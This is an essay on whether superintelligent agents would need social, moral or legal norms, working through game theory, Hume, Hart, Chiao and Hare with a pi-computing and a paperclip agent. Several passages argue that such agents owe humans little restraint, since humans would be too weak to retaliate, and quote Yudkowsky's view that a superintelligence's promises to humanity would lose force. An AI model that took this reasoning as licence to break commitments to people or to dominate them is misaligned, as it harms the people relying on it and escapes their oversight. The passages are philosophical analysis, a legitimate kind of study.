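# Whether superintelligent agents need social, moral or legal rules

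## The question and the notions it uses

Philosophers, game theorists and AI researchers have asked whether agents far more capable than humans would need social, moral or legal rules to live and work with one another, and whether such agents could discard human rules. One camp answers, much as David Hume and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did in explaining rules, that rules make up for human shortcomings (small memories, weak wills, vulnerable bodies, poor information), and concludes that they would be unnecessary without those shortcomings. The other camp thinks many rules have little to do with shortcomings, because they solve problems that arise wherever agents with separate aims share a world, such as choosing one of several equally good arrangements or making a promise that the other side has reason to believe.

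Suppose one superintelligent agent's only goal is to compute digits of pi, and another's is to make paperclips. Both could use the metal in the same asteroid. Neither is hostile to the other, and neither could win a fight without heavy losses. They could still fight, or they could split the asteroid or take turns. If they split it, they have to agree on a boundary, and something has to keep each agent on its own side when the other isn't watching. Two human mining companies in that position would have property law, contracts, courts and some shared sense of fair dealing. The dispute is over how much of this the two agents would have to recreate.

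### Agents, norms and conventions

A superintelligent agent is one that greatly outperforms humans in practically all cognitive tasks, whatever its goals. The pi and paperclip examples come from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones anybody will build. If it is right, we can't assume that two agents will agree about an asteroid just because both are intelligent. Much of the theory concerns flawless reasoners, but a superintelligent agent could fall well short of that and still greatly outperform every human.

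A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow. The word covers social, moral and legal rules, which differ in who issues them, how they are upheld and whom they are supposed to bind. Nobody in particular issued the social rule about how close to stand to a stranger. People uphold it through approval and disapproval, and it is supposed to bind the members of one culture. A legal rule comes from a recognised authority, such as a legislature or the parties to a treaty. It is usually backed by penalties and is supposed to bind everyone within a jurisdiction. Moral rules are harder to classify, but on many accounts no authority enacts them, conscience and blame are the main things that uphold them, and they are supposed to bind anyone able to understand them, inside the group or out. A rule can belong to all three kinds, as a ban on theft usually does.

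*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a pattern of approval and disapproval common across a society encourages it. This makes sanctions part of what a norm is, which suits human societies. For superintelligent agents, however, it would prejudge whether they need sanctions, so the looser definition, which mentions only expectation, is safer here.

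A convention is narrower. It is a regularity that each party prefers to follow if the others do, where another regularity would have served as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. David Lewis introduced the idea in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his conditions in full. Everyone follows the regularity and expects everyone else to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. If all but one conform, everyone wants the last person to conform too, and they would have wanted the same for some alternative regularity that nobody could follow at the same time. All of this is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

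Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because whoever breaks one acts against his own preferences and everyone else's, and invites reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that rational agents could, even so, keep a Lewis convention without thinking that anyone ought to, and without doing anything to violators. The pi and paperclip agents might keep to their line in this way, with no sense of obligation on either side, though for humans the possibility can look like a technicality.

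Enforcement is any sanction that leaves a party worse off for breaking a norm. It is central if one authority applies it, as a court does, and decentralised if the parties apply it themselves, by retaliating or refusing further deals. Some arrangements work without sanctions. A driver who takes the wrong side of the road may crash, but nobody imposes the crash as a punishment. Prisoners of war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, have settled on cigarettes as money with no central guidance. An arrangement is self-enforcing when no party gains by departing from it alone, so it needs no outside authority. The threat of retaliation can be the reason no party gains, so a self-enforcing arrangement may still depend on sanctions. Evidence that superintelligent agents need no central enforcer is therefore not yet evidence that they need no enforcement.

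### Three games

The standard examples come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the tables below, agent A picks a row and agent B picks a column at the same time. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better. A payoff measures how well the outcome serves that agent's own goal, which need not be selfish.

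The asteroid case can be described as a prisoner's dilemma. An agent cooperates by keeping to its own half and defects by also going for the other half.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Greater intelligence does not obviously help. On the standard reasoning, two cleverer agents reach mutual defection sooner, at least as long as nothing outside the payoff table links their choices.

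In the stag hunt, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. If a hunter's partner is hunting stag, the hunter does better by joining in, which yields 2, than by hunting hare, which yields 1. But the hunter may not be sure what the partner will do. If A thinks that B will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected value of 2*p* for A and hunting hare is worth 1, so A hunts stag only when *p* is above one half. Two agents who both prefer the stag can therefore end up hunting hare because neither is confident enough that the other will hunt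 stag.

Pure coordination problems lack even that difficulty. Suppose the agents want to warn each other of debris and can use either of two equally good radio channels.

| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses channel 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses channel 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, and nothing in the payoffs tells them apart. Settling on one equilibrium when several exist is the problem of equilibrium selection, and it arises in the stag hunt as well. Conventions in Lewis's sense are at home in the channel game. A rule against seizing the other half of the asteroid, in the single game above, is not a convention, since each agent would rather break it while the other keeps it. Hunting stag does not count either, because no rival practice would have served as well. (Seumas Miller thinks that it plainly is a convention, and counts this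 against Lewis.)

The tables leave out private information and commitment, both of which occur in real dealings. In the tables, each agent can see the other's payoffs, but parties to a real bargain often have private information, which others cannot check, such as their goals or their reservation price, the worst deal they would still accept. The agents also cannot bind themselves beforehand. A commitment is a step that others can observe and that either guarantees a future choice or leaves the agent worse off if it reverses that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A commits to cooperating whatever B does, B can defect and collect 5. But if A can predict B's move and commits to cooperating exactly when B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Bostrom suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent might make such a commitment by making it one of its final goals to honour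 its earlier commitments and letting others verify the change.

### What "need" could mean

Saying that superintelligent agents need a rule may mean that the rule would be useful to them. A rule that raised both agents' payoffs from 1 to 3 would clearly be useful. But there may be substitutes for it, since the agents might do as well with a fence or by merging into a single agent.

A stronger claim is that the agents could not act together at all without the rule. Lewis's signalling game shows what such a rule might look like. One agent sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The other sees only the signal and picks an act. Both get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. If the states are equally likely and the signals have no shared meaning, the receiver can only guess and is right half the time. If both agents use the same assignment of signals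 to states, the receiver can be right every time, and either assignment will do. Hume made a similar point about promises, which he thought unintelligible without a convention that certain words expose the speaker to a penalty for going back on them. If that is right, even clever agents could not simply agree on everything they need, because agreeing already takes some shared conventions. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea that language began with a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders". Conventions of meaning therefore seem nearly indispensable for agents that deal with each other by messages, in a way that property law does not.

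Another question is whether a rule binds the agents even if it is of no use to them. Members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, discussed this in December 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who writes on artificial intelligence, held that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, the same reasoning will bind superintelligent beings too. Bostrom answered that he was not at all certain that superintelligence implies being moral, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Mutual advantage theories make the problem smaller. They hold that a norm is justified because it leaves every party to it better off, so a norm that does nothing for an agent does not bind that agent. Anyone who thinks cruelty would be wrong even for a being that lost nothing by it needs a different account.

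In any of these senses, agents could need some norms without needing human ones. Conventions by definition could have been different, so a proof that the two agents must have conventions would not show that they must have ours. They might divide asteroids by orbit, by mass, or by some scheme no human would think of. The case for keeping human rules therefore needs a separate argument.

### One agent, several peers, and weaker neighbours

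The scope of the question also depends on which other agents exist. A singleton, in the narrow sense, is a single agent or fully unified group with no rival able to oppose it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) sets out a wider notion that covers any world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A democratic world republic would qualify, even though its people pursued different ends. So would a single self-enforcing moral code that every agent had adopted because the others favoured those who followed it. In this wide sense, a singleton may need norms as much as anyone, or may even consist of them.

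In the narrow sense, the question barely arises, because a prisoner's dilemma requires two parties. A single agent that held both payoffs would add them together for each outcome and choose mutual cooperation, which totals 6, over the other outcomes, which total 5 or 2. It would have nobody to make promises to or punish.

The need for coordination returns once the singleton spreads out. An agent made of software can copy itself, and even copies that share the goal of computing pi, and so have no reason to fight, must decide which of them does which part of the job. Copies that each aim at their own survival would also have plenty to fight about. Parts of one agent that are light years apart cannot consult each other before every move, so they need standing arrangements about who does what.

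*Convention for One (2026)* argues that a single person can have conventions with herself, in the sense that her earlier and later selves coordinate. Kate, who takes a pill at night and cannot remember in the morning whether she did, tips the bottle over as a signal. Tori always feeds her cats before bed, though the morning would do equally well. Andrei Marmor had denied that such conventions were possible, on the ground that nobody is ignorant of his own past behaviour in the way he is ignorant of other people's. An agent with perfect memory would come close to Marmor's picture and would not need Kate's signal. But even alone, it could have reason to settle on one of two equally good practices and stick to it, as Ryan does in another of the paper's examples. His chicken coop has two doors, and in winter he always uses the front one because walking the same way each day keeps the snow trampled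 down. The paper concedes that little or nothing in such habits is normative, and breaking them would merely be inconvenient.

Everything in the three tables applies when a superintelligent agent has several peers, meaning agents of comparable power with different goals. But the norms that hold among these peers need not extend to much weaker beings who live beside them, presumably including humans. If the weaker party can neither retaliate nor offer anything the stronger one could not take, its defection does not harm the stronger one, and the payoffs no longer give the stronger one a reason for restraint.

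### Aristotle's gods and the Extropians

The question is much older than computers. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (chapter 8), Aristotle asks what the gods do, given that they are happy above all other beings. He thinks they do not perform acts of justice, because gods who made contracts and returned deposits would be absurd. He rules out other virtues in a similar way, in a passage that First Things' *Happy Gods* quotes at greater length. Gods have no dangers to face bravely, nobody to be generous to and no bad appetites to restrain, so he concludes that they contemplate. A human being, by contrast, chooses virtuous acts in so far as he lives among other people. Later writers asked a similar question about a society of angels. But contracts would be absurd for Aristotle's gods because they lack nothing, not because they are intelligent. The pi and paperclip agents, however intelligent,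 both want the asteroid, so his argument does not apply to them.

The Extropians returned to the subject in February 1999, when J. Eric Mortensen (1999), in *Moral behavior of SIs*, predicted that superintelligences would develop norms among themselves much like ours, such as norms against killing and stealing. He drew on Robert Axelrod's research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which variants of tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) tend to do well. His prediction applied only to agents that were sentient in roughly the human way, moderately egoistic and capable of empathy. They would value humans as partners only if they were not overwhelmingly more powerful than humans. He admitted that he was probably being too anthropomorphic. When another member proposed that whatever prolongs the universe and fights entropy is moral, Mortensen (1999), in *re: Objective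 morality*, asked whether that was not an arbitrary definition.

Other members doubted that the human picture applied to superintelligences. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: Posthuman mind control* that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems, because goals are a quirk of human cognitive architecture. Bostrom (1999), replying in the same thread, thought this close to a contradiction, because intelligent behaviour is purposeful action and purposes are goals. The asteroid case fits Bostrom's view, since agents with no goals would have nothing to divide.

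A month later, someone on the list asked whether a person given enormous power would keep his word on principle alone once humanity could not make him. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that humans evolved personal integrity only because they are fallible, have different goals and can hurt each other. He argued that an absolute promise stops a mind that has gone wrong and reassures others who will trust nothing less. A "Power", his word for a superintelligence, would see that this justification no longer held, and the promise would lose its force.

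Mortensen and Yudkowsky were considering different cases, so this contradicts Mortensen less than it appears to. Mortensen was thinking of near-equals, while the question put to Yudkowsky concerned one overwhelming agent and a humanity unable to oppose it. If two of Yudkowsky's Powers met at the same asteroid, their greater intelligence might make them infallible, but they would still have different goals and could still hurt each other.

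## The argument that rules answer human limitations

When Yudkowsky predicted that a Power's promises would lose their force, he was applying a more general argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Norms exist to solve problems that human limitations create.
2. Superintelligent agents do not have those limitations.
3. So superintelligent agents have no use for the norms.

The conclusion follows only if the premise about why norms exist means that human limitations are the only thing that makes norms useful, both now and when they began. People might have invented a norm to cope with one problem and kept it because it also solved another. The word "limitation" is also ambiguous, since it could cover both defects in a mind, such as forgetfulness and impatience, and facts that are no one's defect, such as that two people can't both eat the same apple. The argument is most persuasive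 for limitations like forgetfulness, so its strength depends largely on how many norms address those.

The premise about superintelligent agents also goes beyond their definition, which covers only cognitive tasks. An agent could greatly outperform every human at those tasks and still be easy to destroy, short of energy and indifferent to everyone else.

### Chiao on the rule of law

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao applied the argument to law in *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a lecture at Oxford in February 2024 (Chiao 2024). He argued that the value of governing people by law depends on very general facts about them. They can retain and process only so much information, they are prone to bias, favouritism and arbitrariness, and they find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. Rules help them work around these limitations. He called the rule of law a social technology,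 whose value may fall as other technologies take over its main functions. Routledge published a chapter of the same title in the collection *Artificial Intelligence, Humans and the Law* in October 2025.

Chiao's conclusion is weaker than the one in the numbered argument. He claims that agents without the human limitations have *less* reason to value the rule of law, so they may still have some reason to value it. His conclusion is also narrower, because it concerns the rule of law rather than norms in general. The rule of law usually means government by general, public rules that courts apply consistently, and a group can have many norms without it, as most families do.

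He applies the argument to humans as well as to AI systems, since humans might use such systems to overcome their own limitations without relying on general rules. Legal scholars have already proposed something similar, called micro-directives. A traditional rule might set a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, and a traditional standard might tell drivers to go at a reasonable speed. A micro-directive would tell a particular driver that the limit on a wet bend that night is 62. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020) explains their appeal by noting that people can look up a rule but have to collect case law to find out what a standard demands, and that cheap computing makes it easier to attach complex conditions to rules. Some scholars think micro-directives might replace rules and standards entirely, while others expect standards to survive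 as legal goals.

A micro-directive is still a norm. If a computer orders the pi agent to mine only the northern half of the asteroid tonight, the order is less general than a statute, but it works only if the paperclip agent can expect the pi agent to comply.

Superintelligence most clearly removes two of the human failings on Chiao's list, weak memory and slow reasoning. It less clearly removes favouritism. A human judge who favours his cousin is failing at his job, but a paperclip agent that awarded the whole asteroid to paperclip production would be reasoning perfectly well from its own goal. The rule that nobody may judge his own case would therefore still serve a purpose.

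Large groups also struggle to coordinate for more than one reason. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot. One reason he gave is that so many people can't easily work out a complicated plan together, which superintelligent agents presumably could. Hume also thought that each of the thousand would look for an excuse to leave the cost to the rest, a problem that greater intelligence does not solve.

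Some rules of evidence are more likely to become obsolete. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, discusses an imaginary prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and no evidence shows which one is innocent. Sceptics about statistical evidence hold that a court should not convict any prisoner on the 99 per cent probability alone, because it reflects what the group did and not what that prisoner did. Chiao finds this intuition less decisive than it seems, since eyewitness evidence also rests on generalisations about how reliably people identify one another. Whoever is right, the dispute arises only because the court does not know what happened. A court with a complete recording of the yard would not need a rule about convicting on statistics alone, although it would still need the rule against attacking guards.

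In the same article, Chiao suggests that "the rule of law" may name a loose set of values that a legal system could realise in several ways, including some use of algorithms to decide cases. This fits his comparison with technology. Electric lamps replaced candles, but people still wanted light. Agents that gave up courts and statutes might likewise need something else to serve the same purpose.

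Other legal scholars doubt that a substitute would do everything rules do. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) points to considerations of process, such as whether anyone can explain a decision and answer for it, though he does not think they rule out AI judges in every context. These considerations may matter a great deal to a human defendant, but it is much less clear that they would matter to a paperclip maximiser. *Technology As Regulation* also predicts that people will resist technological replacements for rules if the replacements violate dignity or privacy, or if people do not trust them.

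Chesterman (2021), in *We, the Robots?*, calls the rule of law "the epitome of anthropocentrism", because humans make, interpret and enforce its norms and are the main ones subject to them. That is a fair description of law so far, but other agents might also find it useful. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with humans and with one another. But those agents would enter a world that already has courts, so the prediction is weak evidence that they would set up courts where there were none.

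### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume treated property as the centre of justice. In the *Treatise* he argued that the rules of property arise because nature provides less than people want and because people's generosity is limited, so that they care more for themselves and their friends than for strangers.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that rules of property are useful only where scarcity is moderate and generosity limited. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, nobody would bother to mark anything as his own. If everyone cared as much about his neighbour's interests as about his own, nobody would need boundary stones between fields. Justice also gives way at the opposite extremes. After a shipwreck people seize whatever will keep them alive, and a decent man who falls among ruffians can only look after himself. Philosophers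 now call moderate scarcity and limited generosity the circumstances of justice.

Hume's claim that justice would be useless to beings in a different situation does not support the argument from limitations, because neither scarcity nor limited generosity is a failure of intelligence. Scarcity depends on how supplies compare with wants, and generosity depends on what an agent cares about. Both circumstances hold at the asteroid, so a rule that divides the metal would be as useful to the pi and paperclip agents as to two farmers.

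One detail of Hume's account would change for software agents. In the *Treatise* he distinguished satisfactions of the mind, which nobody can take from us, from advantages of the body, which others can destroy but cannot use. Property rules protect possessions because others can both take and use them. But a software agent's body is a collection of chips, and a rival could run its own programs on them. Such an agent's body would need the protection that humans give to possessions, so property rules would have to cover more.

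### Hart's five truisms

H. L. A. Hart drew up a longer list in chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), which michaelgheller's *Laws and Morals, by H.L.A. Hart* reproduces in abridged form. Hart assumed only that most people want to go on living. Given that aim, he argued, five obvious facts about people and their surroundings give them a reason to have certain rules, and no society could last without those rules. He called these rules the minimum content of natural law. He said the facts supply reasons for the rules, not just causes. Feeding infants in a certain way might cause a society to develop a moral code, but it would not be anybody's reason for having one. Because the facts are reasons, we can imagine that one of them is no longer true and ask whether the rule it supports would still have a point.

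Hart himself considered whether beings unlike humans would need the same rules. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own species, and others have nothing to attack with. If humans were no longer vulnerable to each other, he wrote, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish. He also considered angels, who would need no rules of restraint because they are never tempted to harm anyone, and devils, who could not keep such rules because they would destroy others at any cost to themselves.

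| Hart's truism | What it supports | What a superintelligent agent may change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human vulnerability | Bans on killing and injury | Backups and repairs make attacks survivable | Attackers can still destroy machines, energy supplies and data |
| Approximate equality | Mutual restraint and compromise | One agent far outstrips humans, or all its rivals | Peers still cannot subdue one another cheaply |
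| Limited altruism | Rules of restraint, which angels would not need and devils could not keep | Designers give several agents the same goal, or a wide concern for others | Intelligence alone does not make agents share goals |
| Limited resources | Property, exchange and promises | Technology gets more out of each tonne and joule | Some wants have no ceiling, and some things are unique |
| Limited understanding and strength of will | Organised sanctions | Agents see their long-term interests and act on them | Breaking a rule can still pay |

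The argument from limitations depends most on the last row, where Hart deals with defects of the mind. Hart uses those defects to explain why rules about persons, property and promises need enforcement, not why they exist. He says that most people can see the obvious benefits of such rules, but that some give in to temptation because their understanding or will is weak, so the rest need a guarantee that they will not be sacrificed to cheats. He concludes that reason demands "voluntary co-operation in a coercive system". Hume similarly explained property by scarcity and limited generosity, and government by the human habit of preferring near goods to distant ones. If Hart and Hume are right, perfecting everyone's mind would weaken the case for police well before it weakened the case for property.

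Superintelligence might not weaken the case for police by much. Hart says that some people will always want the protection of the rules while breaking them, and a person can want this without being weak-willed. Even a perfectly far-sighted agent defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by defecting.

Superintelligence could do most damage to human arrangements by ending approximate equality of power. Hart thought that if some people were vastly more powerful than the rest, organised sanctions would fail, and the weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. The strong might sometimes fight each other, but the risk of defeat could keep an uneasy peace between them. He expected "rules of a sort" to cover the matters over which these "powers" were unwilling to fight. Two superintelligent agents competing for an asteroid would be in much the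 same position. Humans would be among the weak, like the creatures of inferior strength to whom Hume thought we would owe no justice.

### Backups, stars and slow signals

Suppose the pi agent keeps ten complete copies of itself in ten equal data centres, and a rival burns one of them down. The agent survives, and if all it wants is digits of pi, losing one copy does not matter in itself. But it computes at about nine-tenths of its former rate until it rebuilds, so it would still benefit from a rule against burning data centres. That rule might resemble the law on property damage more than the law on murder, since the rival could pay for the loss. Hart's shelled animals would be in a similar position if they had burrows to lose. A rival that could reach all ten data centres at once could still kill the agent.

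Hart assumed that people want to live. For the pi agent, staying in existence is only a means of getting more digits, but much of Hart's reasoning still applies, because any aim that takes matter and energy gives an agent something to protect.

Abundance would solve only some problems of property. Suppose that two agents each need exactly one star and do not care which. Even if there are enough stars for both, they may choose the same one. If each picks at random from *N* stars without consulting the other, the chance of this is 1/*N*, which is one half with two stars and one in a million with a million. So Hume was right that enough abundance makes property rules nearly pointless, at least for agents whose wants are modest and flexible.

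Most of the agents in this debate have wants that abundance wouldn't satisfy. An agent that aims to compute as many digits of pi as possible never has enough, so a million stars would only postpone its conflict with other agents. Other agents may want the same star, perhaps because it lies between them or because one of them has already built an observatory there. Having plenty of other stars wouldn't settle that dispute, just as wealth doesn't stop people from suing each other over a particular house by the sea.

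Intelligence also cannot make light travel faster. If two agents live four light years apart, each sees the other as it was four years ago, and must wait at least eight years for an answer to a question. An agent that predicts well could infer much of what it has not yet observed. But the other agent may be just as complicated, may be trying to predict it in return, and may hold private information, which creates separate problems for trade.

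Messages are delayed even on one planet. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to cover 20,000 kilometres, roughly the distance along the ground to the far side of the Earth. An agent that took a billion reasoning steps per second would take 67 million in that time. The faster such agents think, the more steps they take while waiting for news of one another, so in this one respect superintelligence makes a limitation worse. Like the scattered parts of a singleton, such agents could use standing rules, much as the governors of distant colonies needed instructions that would last until the next ship.

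### Hive-bees and sixty societies

Much of the content of human norms comes from the history of one species. That is a reason to expect superintelligent agents to have different norms, but not a reason to expect them to have none. Similarly, people who talk to each other have good reason to have a word for water, even though the particular word English uses is an accident of history.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin separated the question of which moral norms a species would have from whether it would have any. He supposed that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. But he also thought that the bee, or any other social animal whose intellect developed as far as ours, would gain some feeling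 of right and wrong. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way of controlling its population. Darwin doubted this because so many human societies had practised infanticide. They disagreed about which norms a more intelligent bee would have, but neither suggested that it would have none.

Darwin derived conscience from social instincts combined with intellect. The pi agent has no social instincts, so nothing in his account suggests that it would ever feel guilty. If it needs norms, the reason must be problems like the asteroid, not its feelings about them.

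Anthropologists have since checked how much the content of morality varies among humans. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Drawing on game theory, they predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages about these behaviours and coded whether people treated them as morally good or bad. All the judgements they found were favourable except one, from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies,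 and about equally often in every region.

Because Curry and his colleagues searched for cooperative behaviour, they could show that people approve of it, but not that morality consists only of cooperation. When a behaviour is missing from a record, the people may have had no view of it, or the ethnographer may never have asked. The seven headings are broad, so two societies that both praise respect for possessions may disagree about whether anyone can own land.

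The bigger difficulty for superintelligent agents is that all 60 societies consist of humans, who share every one of Hart's five facts. We would see the same pattern whether norms solved problems that any group of agents has or made up for weaknesses that humans have everywhere. So the finding is evidence that much of human morality is less arbitrary than it looks, but it doesn't show which of the two camps is right. The seven behaviours also wouldn't all carry over equally well. Respect for prior possession would suit two agents mining the same asteroid, but helping kin has no obvious counterpart unless an agent's copies count as its family.

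### Which norms would lapse

The premise that norms exist only to solve problems of human limitation is false for property, promises and the conventions that keep agents out of each other's way, because these are useful wherever agents with separate goals want the same things or need to know what the others will do. A ban on attack would also remain useful among peers, though if they had backups, much of it might become a rule about compensation. The premise that superintelligent agents lack human limitations holds fairly well for memory, calculation and self-control, but it fails or needs a separate argument for bodies, resources and news from far away.

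Where both premises hold, the argument works. Many countries let people cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman within a few days, because buyers give in to pressure and regret it later. An agent that never bought anything against its own judgement would not need that rule. A perfect reasoner, like the archangel imagined by the philosopher R. M. Hare, also seems not to need rules that merely save us the trouble of working out each case afresh.

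If a superintelligent agent surrounded only by humans has little use for mutual restraint, that is because the humans are weak, not because the agent is intelligent. It would need mutual restraint again if it faced a rival as strong as itself.

Many rules answer human limitations but also serve other purposes. Limitation periods stop people from suing over events long past, partly because witnesses forget. Perfect records would solve that problem. But anyone who wants to build on a piece of land also benefits from knowing that nobody else can claim it after a certain date, and perfect records would not provide that certainty.

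## Rules as savings of thought, and rules a perfect reasoner would still want

Hare described his archangel, who needs no rules to save him thought, in a lecture he later developed into the book *Moral Thinking* (1981).

### Hare's archangel and prole

In his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people apply simple principles they learned earlier, such as keeping promises, and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they look at the whole case and choose a judgement they could accept whichever of the people involved they turned out to be. Hare thought critical thinking would always favour the action that is best overall for everyone affected.

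Suppose Hare has promised his children a picnic on the river, and a lifelong friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. The principles Hare has learned require him both to keep the promise and to look after his friend. He can't do both, and he can only decide which to do by critical thinking.

Hare's archangel has superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and he uses critical thinking alone. He takes in every feature of a new situation at once, including the consequences of each option, and forms a prescription for exactly that case. The prole, a name Hare took from George Orwell, is the opposite extreme. He cannot think critically even when he has time, so he must get his principles from other people. Everyone else is a mixture of the two, and Hare thought that the more we resemble the prole at a given time,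 the more we should rely on simple principles.

Hare gave several reasons why humans need simple principles. People cannot learn very complicated ones, and someone who had learned none would be like a driver deciding from scratch at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. People often have to act under stress and without time to think. They also "cook" their reasoning, as when someone persuades himself that a lie to get out of trouble will do others very little harm. These are all human limitations, close to the weak understanding and will on Hart's list, so Hare's case for simple principles doesn't apply to an agent without those limitations.

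The archangel still has principles of a kind. Hare distinguished general principles, which are short and unspecific, from universal ones, which apply to every exactly similar case and name no individual. Universal principles can be as detailed as you like, so the archangel's might have a great many clauses, including some about picnics, friends and the length of the afternoon.

Hare's archangel is impartial as well as clever. The pi agent could think as well as the archangel but use that ability only to get more digits. It would then not need simple principles, but it would lack the impartial judgement that replaces them in Hare's account. It might also lack the archangel's knowledge, since no amount of reasoning guarantees that it can find out the paperclip agent's reservation price. Hare warned that people who overestimate themselves may end up as fallen archangels, and a superintelligent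 agent could also overestimate itself.

### When it pays to depart from a rule

The economist Ronald Heiner made the comparison between rules and case-by-case judgement exact in 1983. He asked when an agent does better with an extra action available to it, given that it will sometimes use the action at the wrong time. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out his answer, which applies to rules if the extra action is breaking one. It uses five quantities:

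- π is the proportion of cases in which departing from the rule is right (it has nothing to do with the pi agent's digits).
- *r* is the probability that the agent departs when departing is right.
- *w* is the probability that it departs when departing is wrong.
- *g* is the gain from departing rightly.
- *ℓ* is the loss from departing wrongly.

Per case, the agent can expect to gain π*rg* from its good departures and to lose (1 − π)*wℓ* from its bad ones. Allowing itself to depart pays if the gain is larger, which is the same as saying that

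*r*/*w* > (*ℓ*/*g*) × (1 − π)/π

Hare's seat belt example illustrates this. Suppose that seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, perhaps because the car catches fire and an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear. Leaving the belt off is then right in 5 per cent of severe collisions, so π = 0.05. If the stakes are equal, *r*/*w* must exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19. Unbuckling whenever he expects a fire is therefore better than always wearing the belt only if the driver is more than 19 times as likely to unbuckle before a collision in which the belt would increase his risk as before one in which it would reduce it. Nobody can do that, so it makes sense always to wear the belt.

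More competent agents meet the condition more easily. For agents that judge correctly equally often in both kinds of case, the table gives the minimum proportion of cases in which departing from the rule must be right for departures to be worthwhile.

| Agent judges correctly | *r*/*w* | Equal stakes | Loss ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 9 | over 10% | over 53% |
| 95% | 19 | over 5% | over 34% |
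| 99% | 99 | over 1% | over 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | over 0.1% | over 1% |

An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time would only break even by deciding case by case whether to wear a seat belt, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time would gain. The archangel, as the limiting case, never departs from a rule wrongly, so *w* is zero and departures are worth allowing if they are ever useful.

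But an agent's reliability also depends on its surroundings. Heiner held that reliability falls as the surroundings become more volatile, and Langlois adds, following the economist Ludwig Lachmann, that other people's actions are much harder to predict than nature. The pi agent may forecast solar storms far better than any human does, but the paperclip agent is as clever as the pi agent and may be trying to surprise it. If both improve together, neither will necessarily become more reliable at predicting what the other will do.

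In one of Langlois's games, an agent gets 3 if it matches the other agent's choice among three actions and 0 if it does not, but it can also take a fourth action that always gives 2. Trying to match gives, on average, 3 times the chance of success, so if that chance is below two thirds, the agent does better to take the fourth action every time. Two superintelligent agents might therefore follow fairly crude rules towards each other, although either could handle a human case by case.

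In later work with Thomas Miceli, Langlois pointed out that completely stable surroundings produce rule-like behaviour too. If the other agent always chooses action 1, the best reply is to always choose action 1. A perfect reasoner would do the same, so this behaviour doesn't depend on incompetence.

### Rules as stored bargains

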